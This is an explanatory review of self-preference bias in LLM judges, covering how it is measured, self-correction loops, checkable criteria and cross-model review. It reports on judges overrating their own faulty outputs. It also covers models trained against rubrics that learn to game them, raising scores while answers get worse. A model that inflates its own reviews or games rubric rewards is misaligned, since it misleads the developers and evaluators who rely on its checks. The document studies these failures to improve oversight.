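# Reducing self-preference in LLM critics: checkable criteria, item-by-item scoring and review by a different model

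## How a language model favours its own work, and how this is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the checking of other LLMs' output. A model may score benchmark answers, supply the reward signal used to train another model, or review code before a programmer accepts it. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Often, though, the same model does the work and checks it, and a model tends to give its own output more credit than it deserves.

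The generator is the model that produced the output under review. A critic, or reviewer, is a model that examines an output to list its defects or score it. A judge is a critic that returns a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between outputs. The same model can fill all three roles if the prompt is changed.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that splits a restaurant bill equally. The model writes one that divides the total by the number of diners and rounds each share to the nearest cent. For a bill of $10.00 and three diners, the function returns three shares of $3.33, which add up to $9.99. The programmer pastes the function into a new session with the same model and asks for a review. The model praises the handling of rounding and approves the code.

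That story doesn't show why the bug got through. The model might have approved the same bug in anybody's code, or it might have caught the bug in another model's function. Only the second case would be self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably than equally good outputs from other models. The term describes a pattern in scores and does not imply vanity or self-awareness.

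### Three formats for a verdict

In pairwise comparison the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one: "Which of these bill-splitting functions is better, A or B, or is it a tie?" In direct assessment it sees one output and gives it a number: "Rate this function from 1 to 10." In rubric-based evaluation it works through a list of criteria, each usually with a yes-or-no answer: "Do the shares always add up to the bill?"

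In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both possible orders, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 23.8%. Researchers therefore usually run each comparison twice with the positions swapped, which doubles the number of judge calls, and the number of pairs already grows with the square of the number of systems. Direct assessment needs only one call per output, but one judge may give an 8 where another gives a 6, and two outputs of slightly different quality can easily get the same score. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that rubrics avoid both order effects and the need to calibrate a scale. Rubrics also suit measurement, because a researcher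 who knows whether a criterion is met can mark each yes or no as right or wrong.

### How researchers found the bias

Zheng and colleagues tested for what they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, by comparing the win rates that LLM judges and human raters gave six models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, the judges also over-rated some other models, and there was little data, so the researchers were not sure they had found the bias. A controlled experiment looked hard because it is not easy to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

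In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested for self-preference using news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised articles from two datasets, then compared their own summaries with those of the other models and of human writers, without labels showing who wrote which. Bias can be detected from these comparisons without human ratings. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that GPT-4 gives a 70% probability that its own summary is better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives a 55% probability that its own is better than GPT-4's. If both judges applied the same standard, the two probabilities would add up to 100%, whichever model writes better summaries, but here they add up to 125%. The real scores also added up to more than 100%. Such a sum shows that the two judges cannot both be right, but not which of them overrates its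 own work.

Panickssery and colleagues also linked self-preference to self-recognition. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other models and humans with 73.5% accuracy, and when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed this ability, self-preference rose and fell linearly with it. Researchers still dispute whether recognition causes the preference. Later models also show the bias. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, judges tended to score their own outputs more favourably.

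### Self-review in a loop

A model's mistakes in reviewing its own work matter more when it acts on the review. In a self-refinement loop, a model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and rewrites the answer using that feedback, for as many rounds as the developer allows. Early reports found that such loops raised accuracy considerably. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributed some of those gains to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without them, it fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-4 was tested on 200 questions, so its drop amounts to 13 answers. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's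 accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

Other gains from self-correction came from clearer instructions. In one earlier experiment, models had to write a text that used a long list of given words, and the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the clearer instructions in the original prompt, first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

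This does not prove self-preference. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the maths problems, as a model that favoured its own work would. But when it did change an answer, it turned a right one into a wrong one more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct, and they suspect that being asked for a review pushes a model away from a good first answer.

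Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, came closer to measuring the bias. They had a model repeatedly rewrite its own output, keeping a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. In each round, they measured the average gap between the model's scores and the true quality of its output. One GPT-4 run started from a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4's translation reversed the meaning, saying that healthy rats developed diabetes. On a scale from 0 (perfect) down to −25, a human rater and GPT-4 both gave the translation −11. After two rewrites, the translation still contained the same error. The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0.

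Over 50 translations and ten rounds, GPT-4's average gap grew from 8.1 points to 14.6, and that of Google's Gemini from 9.6 to 17.6. The graduate student who marked the translations saw no measurable improvement in them. Only one student marked them, but an automatic translation metric showed the same pattern. The gap was smaller with larger models and with accurate feedback from outside the loop. As a measure of self-preference, the gap is limited because it compares a model's scores with the truth, not with the scores the model would give to somebody else's work, so a model that overrates all work would look just as biased.

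Later results on self-correction are more favourable, but they don't overturn the earlier conclusion. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) describes a prompting method that helps models find and fix their own wrong answers without outside feedback. Its test problems average 52 words and mostly have a number or a name as the answer, so they are very different from reviewing a report or a codebase. Results also differ for models that reason at length before giving a verdict, as the experiments below show.

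### Lenient, better or biased

A judge can give its own output high marks for three different reasons, which a table of average scores does not distinguish. It may be lenient and pass the missing cent in any model's function. It may be right to prefer its own function, because that function returns shares that add up and the rival's does not. Or it may over-credit itself, passing the missing cent in its own code but catching it in other models' code.

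Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified self-preference from bias by using tasks with known answers: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of short programming tasks with tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, with every comparison run in both orders. Earlier studies had often compared each judge with a different set of models, which made it hard to tell whether one judge was more biased than another or had only been compared with weaker models.

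The analysis then keeps only the problems on which exactly one of the two answers is right. The judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is right, and harmful self-preference if it is wrong.

Most of the self-preference of strong models was legitimate, in that their own answer was in fact correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge in the group, picked its own answer, that answer was correct 97.3% of the time on maths, 84.1% on knowledge and 85.1% on code. For the small Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 51.8%, 33.3% and 53.4%. Models that were better at solving the tasks were generally also better at judging answers, with correlations of 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on knowledge and 0.90 on code.

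When its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own in 86.2% of cases on maths, 73.5% on knowledge and 62.7% on code. Most of a strong model's self-preference can still be legitimate, because it is seldom the one in the wrong. In an invented example, a model is right and its opponent wrong on 200 problems, and the reverse holds on 5. If the model picks its own answer on 190 of the 200 and on 4 of the 5, then 98% of its self-preference is legitimate (190 of 194), even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

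The second percentage matters more to anyone who wants a model to review its own work. A review is useful only when something is wrong with the output, and a judge that correctly favours its own good answers has not found any bugs.

Qwen2.5-72B's 86.2% is an equally weighted average across seven opponents. It scored 100% against five of them but only 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A strong model rarely fails where a weak one succeeds, so the rounder figures are probably based on only a handful of problems each. Across the group, stronger models tended to favour their own wrong answers more on maths and knowledge, but Llama-3.3-70B, also a strong model, favoured its own wrong maths answers in only 34.3% of cases. Some of this may be poor judging rather than self-preference, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it.

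Judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict. In the main experiment they had to answer immediately with a single label. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen2.5-32B reason step by step first, its harmful self-preference on maths fell from 71.0% to 56.2%. For a version of the model trained for long reasoning, the rate was 34.6%. The drop on knowledge questions was smaller. The fall from 71.0% to 56.2% is the cleaner comparison because it uses the same model both times, while the long-reasoning judges were separately trained models judging their own, different answers.

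### The false-pass rate and the self-preference ratio

The harmful self-preference of Chen and colleagues says how often a judge sides with its own errors. It does not say how the judge treats the errors of others. Pombal and colleagues supply that comparison and adapt the measure to rubrics. Their starting point is the false-pass rate: among the criteria that an output really fails, the share that the judge marks as met. For a judge $J$ and a generator $G$,

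$$\text{FPR}(J,G)=\frac{\text{failed criteria of } G \text{ that } J \text{ marks as met}}{\text{all failed criteria of } G}$$

The self-preference ratio divides the judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its average rate on the outputs of unrelated models:

$$R_{\text{self}}(J)=\frac{\text{FPR}(J,J)}{\text{average of FPR}(J,G)\text{ over unrelated } G}$$

Researchers call this the HSPP ratio, after Chen and colleagues' term "harmful self-preference propensity". A value of 1 means no bias, and a value above 1 means the judge is more lenient towards its own outputs. "Unrelated" models exclude the judge's family, which is the other models in the same developer's line that share training data and methods with it. A second version of the ratio keeps the same denominator but uses the judge's average false-pass rate on outputs from the other models in its family as the numerator.

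An example with invented numbers shows how the ratios are calculated. A judge's own outputs fail 200 criteria, and the judge marks 30 of them as met, a false-pass rate of 15%. Five unrelated models also fail 200 criteria each, and the judge passes 20 from each, a rate of 10%. The self-preference ratio is 15/10, or 1.5. If the judge also passes 24 of 200 failed criteria in a sibling model's work, a rate of 12%, the family ratio is 1.2. At the 10% rate for unrelated models, the judge would still pass 20 of its own 200 failures, so removing only the bias would prevent 10 of the 30 false passes.

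A ratio also doesn't show how high the underlying rates are. A judge that passes 4 in 1,000 of its own failures and 1 in 1,000 of everyone else's has a ratio of 4, but the bias adds only three wrong passes per 1,000 failures. Pombal and colleagues publish the counts behind their ratios, so readers can calculate the rates. The rows below come from two benchmarks where a program can check whether each criterion is met. In LiveCodeBench, each criterion is a hidden test that the code should pass, and in IFEval, each is an instruction such as "no commas".

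| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures marked as met | Average rate on unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 396 of 1,042 (38.0%) | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | IFEval | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | IFEval | 141 of 143 (98.6%) | 95.8% | 1.03 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 pass the same share of their own failed tests. Their ratios differ by a factor of twelve because GPT-5 is far stricter with other models' code. If GPT-5 had passed 5% of the other models' failures instead of 1.9%, its ratio would have been under 8, even though it would have caught the same number of its own bugs. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has almost no self-preference, but it is nearly useless as a reviewer on this benchmark because it passes practically everything. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval is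 based on 32 failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, which is compatible with no bias.

The difference between a rate and a ratio also matters for whether reasoning helps. Pombal and colleagues varied GPT-5's reasoning effort on IFEval and found a ratio of 1.71 at the low setting and 1.60 at the high one, which is well within the noise. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio rose from 1.56 to 1.63. These results can be consistent with the fall that Chen and colleagues measured, because reasoning that catches more errors in all models' outputs would lower a judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs but could leave the ratio unchanged.

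A high ratio does not show which model should do the reviewing. The ratio compares how one judge treats outputs from different models, but a developer choosing a reviewer needs to compare several judges on outputs from the same generator. The useful measure for that choice is each judge's false-pass rate, meaning how often it passes faulty outputs from that generator. A less biased model can easily have a higher rate if it is bad at finding bugs.

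Developers have three main remedies for self-preference. Checkable criteria replace a question such as "is this bill-splitting function good?" with one that a program or inspection can settle, such as "do the shares add up to the bill?" In item-by-item scoring, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. In cross-model review, the judge is a model that did not write the output and that may cost less to run.

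## Judging against checkable criteria

The strongest argument for checkable criteria is that they leave a model little room to favour its own work. A reviewer asked whether a bill-splitting function is "good" can give it credit for tidy variable names and treat a rounding error as minor, or do the opposite, and nobody can show that either verdict is wrong. If the question is whether three shares of a $10.00 bill add up to $10.00, a false "yes" is easy to expose because anyone can add the shares. Fixing the criterion before the output exists also prevents the reviewer from picking a standard that happens to suit the output.

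Benchmark designers often argue that explicit criteria set in advance leave less to subjective preference. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing, gives this reason for having four LLM judges mark answers against the official marking scheme. This holds only if models apply objective criteria objectively, which Pombal and colleagues tested and found to be only partly true.

### From "robust" to a list of tests

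Criteria differ in how much judgment they require from the reviewer. A program can check "the shares add up to the bill" by running the function. A model can answer a yes-or-no question of fact, such as "does the report give the company's 2024 revenue as $3.1 million?", by comparing the report with the accounts. Two careful readers may disagree about "is the tone reassuring?", so it is not checkable even though it is a yes-or-no question.

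"The code should be robust" is as vague as the question about tone. It becomes checkable once somebody asks what a failure would look like. For the bill-splitting function, an invented list of acceptance criteria might look like this:

| Part of "robust" | Criterion | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Loses no money | For every bill from $0.01 to $100.00 and every party of 1 to 12, the shares add up exactly to the bill | A program, over 120,000 cases |
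| Splits fairly | No two shares differ by more than one cent | A program |
| Rejects impossible input | Zero diners or a negative bill produces an error, not a number | A program |
| Explains its rounding | The documentation says who pays a leftover cent | A reader, from the text |
| Helps the user | Error messages are clear to a non-programmer | A reader's opinion |

Checking the first criterion would have revealed the missing cent. The last criterion is still a matter of opinion. A developer could tighten it to "the message names the input that caused the error", which a critic can check by inspection, but a message that meets this criterion can still confuse people.

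Research groups have arrived at similar rules for writing such lists. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had expert annotators write 2 to 10 criteria for each of 1,147 tasks. Each criterion was a yes-or-no question about exactly one requirement. The annotators saw the instruction but no responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to an answer. Two of them wrote lists independently, and a senior reviewer merged the lists and removed anything subjective or inessential. The lists also covered unstated requirements. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them.

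*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) favours yes-or-no criteria over graded scales because human labellers can reproduce each other's yes-or-no answers, while a scale needs its own design and much more subjective calibration. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model follow much the same rules. The model works out what the task requires, sketches what a strong answer must cover and how answers are likely to fail, then writes four to seven questions that a reviewer can check independently.

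Each criterion should contain only one requirement, because judges often give credit when an answer meets only part of a criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which one judge credited a medical or scientific answer with meeting a criterion and three stronger judges all disagreed. In 36.0% of the cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the required claim. A weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions used to classify the cases.

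Splitting compound criteria deals with the largest group of errors. For the other two groups, a developer can ask the judge to point to the words that meet the criterion. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that fixes the interpretation of each criterion in advance, requires textual evidence for each score, and then calibrates the scores against human ones. It agreed with human scores better than other methods did in most, but not all, of the settings tested.

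### Objective criteria read by a model

Pombal and colleagues tested twelve models: three Gemma 3 models from Google, two Llama 4 models from Meta, three Qwen3 models from Alibaba, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model did every task and then judged the work of all twelve.

The two benchmarks with criteria that a program can check were IFEval, which supplied 541 prompts, and LiveCodeBench, which supplied 177 programming problems. Each of the problems' 5,685 tests became a criterion. The judges, who could not run anything, read the text or code and said whether it met the criterion, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the program's results. The researchers told the judges in the IFEval judging prompt that each criterion was objective and that an output either met it or did not.

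On IFEval the bias was small. Eleven of the twelve self-preference ratios were above 1, but most were between 1.03 and 1.15, and the 95% interval excluded 1 for only two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. The ratios suggest a slight general tendency towards self-preference, although they are not independent results because the judges all marked the same outputs.

The judges' overall error rates on IFEval were a bigger problem. Eight of the twelve judges wrongly passed more than 60% of the criteria that unrelated models had failed. Many models apparently find it hard to check criteria by reading, even when a few lines of code could do it.

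On LiveCodeBench the ratios varied far more, as these six judges show:

| Judge | IFEval ratio (95% interval) | LiveCodeBench ratio (95% interval) | Own failed tests marked as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 128 of 337 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (includes 1) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 115 of 578 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 253 of 853 |
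| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 1,629 of 2,095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 926 of 1,772 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 60 of 953 |

GPT-5's accuracy on the same benchmark was 0.97 despite its ratio of 20, because accuracy counts every verdict on all twelve models' code, including the many tests that the code really passed. GPT-5 writes good code, so it had only 337 failed tests of its own to misjudge. It wrongly marked 128 of them (38%) as passes, but these errors make up only about 2% of its verdicts on its own code and a much smaller share of all its verdicts.

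The ratio means that GPT-5 is about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that fails a test if the code is its own. The effect on its own score is much smaller, because GPT-5's code really passed about 94% of the tests and the wrong passes would raise that figure to about 96% at most. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.34, but its wrong passes could add almost 29 percentage points to its score. Maverick is therefore the worse judge of itself for someone comparing models on a leaderboard, but the 38% matters more to a programmer who asks GPT-5 to find bugs in its own code. Part of GPT-5's ratio could arise because the bugs a good programmer leaves behind are harder to find, though a large gap remained under the difficulty controls that Pombal and colleagues tried.

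The contrast between the two benchmarks suggests that equally objective criteria can differ in how easy they are to check. A judge can see whether a text contains a comma. To predict whether code passes a test, it has to work through the code with the test's input, and a mistaken assumption about the code can lead it to the wrong result. This leaves much more room for error, and the errors can favour the judge's own output.

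A program that runs the tests can't favour a model's own code, because it compares the function's result with the expected one regardless of who wrote the function. Running LiveCodeBench's tests exposes all 337 of GPT-5's failures, including the 128 that GPT-5 judged correct when it read the code. Even when a criterion is objective, a model that reads the work can still misjudge it, including in its own favour. Developers should therefore run tests wherever they can and use a model only for criteria that no program can settle.

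### Answer keys

Many facts can't be checked by running code, but someone who knows the right answer can write it down. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, studied this case using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against the extracted marking schemes, which included the official answer where the examiners had published one.

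The judges showed no sign of preferring answers from their own model family. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. Making a judge reason harder barely changed its scores.

Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for twelve of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut the judges' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable, and raised the scores by 7.4% of full marks. Almost all the benefit of the marking scheme therefore came from the official answer. Without it, a judge has to solve the problem itself rather than compare two texts, so its own mistakes affect the marking.

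This is the best evidence that a model can apply checkable criteria without favouring models from its own family, but the study covered only two model families and 24 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest bias. No human graded the models' answers, so Lin could check the judges' marks only against an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers. The results don't contradict those from LiveCodeBench, because comparing an answer with a key is much easier than predicting what code will do.

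### Criteria that need judgment

HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Some criteria are close to factual, while others concern how well the reply communicates or whether it handles a possible emergency properly. No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models, one from each family, as their reference.

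A judge's bias toward a model was its score minus the reference score, less the judge's average difference across all twelve models. A judge that is equally lenient to every model therefore shows no bias. On this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on a 100-point scale. Nine of the other eleven judges gave GPT-5 too few points, and the most generous, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave it 1.9 too many.

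Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points, the most in the group. Not all of that is self-preference, because six other judges also overrated it, by 3.1 to 4.9 points. The two Llama judges showed no self-preference. Llama 4 Scout scored itself 2.6 points above the reference, but five other judges scored it even higher, and both Llama models were less likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models.

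A bonus of four or five points can change a ranking. GPT-5's bonus did not affect its rank because it already led the benchmark by about eight points. But the models in third to sixth place had reference scores within 3.4 points of one another, so a similar bonus could have moved the sixth-place model into third.

These figures may well be too low. Each judge's own family had a vote in the reference, so an error the judge shared with its family could enter the reference and not be counted as bias. When the researchers removed OpenAI's vote, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

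Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 211,872 verdicts to find out what made judges especially over-generous to their own work. When a judge assessed its own work, the odds of an over-generous verdict rose by an extra factor of 6.5 for conversations about communication, though that estimate is very rough, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. The extra factor was 2.2 for emergency referrals, with an interval from about 1.2 to 3.9, and 2.1 for global health. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, showed no such effect compared with criteria about accuracy.

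Negatively worded criteria also increased the bias, but only by a factor of 1.08, so a criterion's wording matters much less than its subject. A negatively worded criterion describes a fault, such as "is overly verbose", and the judge has to answer yes if the fault is present. A judge that overlooks the fault in its own answer therefore gives that answer too much credit.

Removing the criteria on which judges disagreed reduced self-preference. This is an easy way to filter a benchmark, where a few missing criteria do little harm. It is riskier in a review of real work, where judges may disagree about a criterion because the defect is subtle. It is better to send those criteria to a person or rewrite them.

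Very broad criteria do not remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Before ranking them, the models scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The models also favoured their own answers when they ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without criteria.

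Asking "How useful is the response for providing high-quality clinical care?" is close to asking whether the answer is good, so the result isn't surprising. The design also weakens the test a little, because the judges did not have to base their rankings on their scores and could score five qualities carefully, then rank the answers by overall impression.

LLM judges can be too strict as well as too lenient on subjective criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with human experts on 100 samples. When the experts said that a criterion was violated, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time. Overall the judges were stricter than the experts, probably because they gave less credit for partly met criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) reported weaker results for single criteria on hard cases, where even widely used judges such as GPT-4o struggled. A judge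 that is reliable on one kind of criterion may not be reliable on another, and the obvious way to check is to mark a small sample by hand.

### Who writes the criteria

Writing a good list of criteria takes work, so it is tempting to let a model do it. Zhang and colleagues needed two annotators and a senior reviewer for each task, and HealthBench needed physicians.

Zhang and colleagues measured how judges' accuracy depends on who writes the criteria. Seven LLM judges each chose the better of two responses, once with no criteria, once with criteria they had written themselves and once with human-written criteria. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preference in 51.5% of the pairs with no criteria, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human ones. For all seven judges, from the older GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human criteria than with their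 own.

The researchers chose hard pairs, such as ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary work. But more computing did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 self-written lists instead of 4.

Five existing methods for generating criteria recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human lists. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been sensible, but others reversed the verdict. For example, one user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it, while the model-written criteria covered the arithmetic. Using the model's list, the judge accepted a response that assumed a rate of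 3% and rejected the one that asked for the rate.

The example shows how the bias can return when the generator writes its own criteria. A model that assumes 3% without comment in its answer is likely to write criteria that don't check whether the rate is justified. A judge can then apply those criteria perfectly and still approve the answer. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the judges reviewed other models' responses.

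Programming offers more direct evidence. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes faults in code reappearing in the tests when the same model writes the code and then the tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models shown buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug, and fewer that exposed it, than models shown the corrected version.

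In the bill-splitting example, such a test would require a $10.00 bill for three diners to give three shares of $3.33, and the function would pass. Having a program run the test keeps favouritism out of the verdict, but the choice of test can still be biased or simply wrong.

Writing the tests from the specification before any code exists helps, but it doesn't remove the manual work. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models caught more faults when they worked out the expected results from a description of the intended behaviour, though people still had to check those results. Coverage is also a problem. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), test suites written by models missed far more of the bugs in human-written code than in model-written code, which suggests that models mostly test for the kinds of mistake that models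 make.

With only two human-written criteria per task, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' pairs, compared with 58.0% when it used a full list of criteria it wrote itself. Eight human-written criteria raised its accuracy to 85.3%. A developer with little time could therefore write the two or three most important requirements and let a model propose the rest.

Existing lists of criteria can also help. *RubricRAG* (2026) gave a model human-written criteria from similar questions before asking it to write new ones. Of the methods tested, this one produced scores that agreed best with scores based on human criteria. But the correlations across all the methods ranged from 0.33 to 0.55, too low for the model's list to replace the human one.

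Even with human-written criteria, the judges' accuracy levelled off at around 85%. In one case the criteria required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that response B did not contain it but still chose B for its better explanation, treating a requirement as one merit among several.

### Meeting the criteria without getting better

A reviewer working from a list of criteria checks only what is on the list. If no criterion covers whether the bill-splitting function handles foreign currencies, the reviewer won't assess it. This is a minor problem in a single review, but it grows when a model learns from the verdicts, because training then pushes the model towards whatever meets the listed criteria and away from whatever the list omits.

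Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. A judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, much of the apparent progress was false. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With GPT-oss-120B as the judge, the share they rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

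A stronger judge solved much of that problem, but it could not fix flaws in the criteria themselves. The researchers had the three frontier judges compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they were given the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

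The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the lists went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing facts that ought to appear is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physician-written criteria have a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on things an answer should contain.

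This evidence is limited because the researchers trained each version only once and because the verdict against the trained model came from other LLMs rather than physicians. Still, LLM judges usually favor longer answers, which should have helped the trained model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical consultations. After training against a list of criteria, the models' coverage of the required content rose by 5 points, but the appropriateness of their answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The damage looked smaller when the judge came from the same family as the training judge, so developers checking for this problem should use a judge from another family.

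An average score can hide the decline. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality fell systematically while the total rose, so it makes sense to track each aspect separately. Researchers have also tried to make the list of criteria harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on a template that satisfies all of them.

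An ordinary code review involves no training, but a loop that rewrites an output until it passes every criterion applies a milder version of the same pressure. Adding criteria about what must not appear, such as "contains no claim without a source", would correct some of the imbalance. Judges are slightly more biased on negatively worded criteria, by a factor of 1.08, but these criteria are still worth adding because they cover faults that the list would otherwise miss. A developer can also keep a few criteria out of the generator's prompt and use them only for the final check. If the output passes the criteria that the generator saw but fails the hidden ones, the loop has raised the score more than it has improved the output.

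## Scoring item by item instead of giving one verdict

Even with a good list of criteria, a judge can give a single score based on its impression of the whole output. Suppose a model reviews its own bill-splitting function and gives it 8 out of 10. The layout, variable names and comments are in the model's own style, and that familiarity may have raised the score. A reader can't tell from the 8 whether it did, or whether the function lost two points for the missing cent or for something trivial.

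*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a halo effect, in which one stylistic cue, such as the judge's own formatting habits, raises the marks for several qualities at once. Scoring item by item should confine this effect to the criteria where style matters. A liking for the style may still affect the judge's answer to "are the comments clear?", but it has no obvious bearing on "do the shares add up to the bill?".

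Item-by-item scores also show where the judge went wrong. If the model marks "the shares add up to the bill" as met, a programmer can test that claim in seconds. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes software for running published checklist methods, recommends checklists because their results are detailed and easy to interpret.

The argument is plausible, but the experiments support it only in part.

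### Three ways to use the same list

A developer with five criteria can call the judge once per criterion, put all five in one call and ask for five verdicts, or put all five in one call and ask for one score for the whole output. The first two designs are item-by-item scoring, and the third is direct assessment with the criteria listed in the prompt.

Pombal and colleagues compared all three formats with pairwise comparison on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They used the nine judges with public weights and left out GPT-5 and the two Claude models to save money. Every format included the same criteria, so differences in bias could not come from the information given to the judge.

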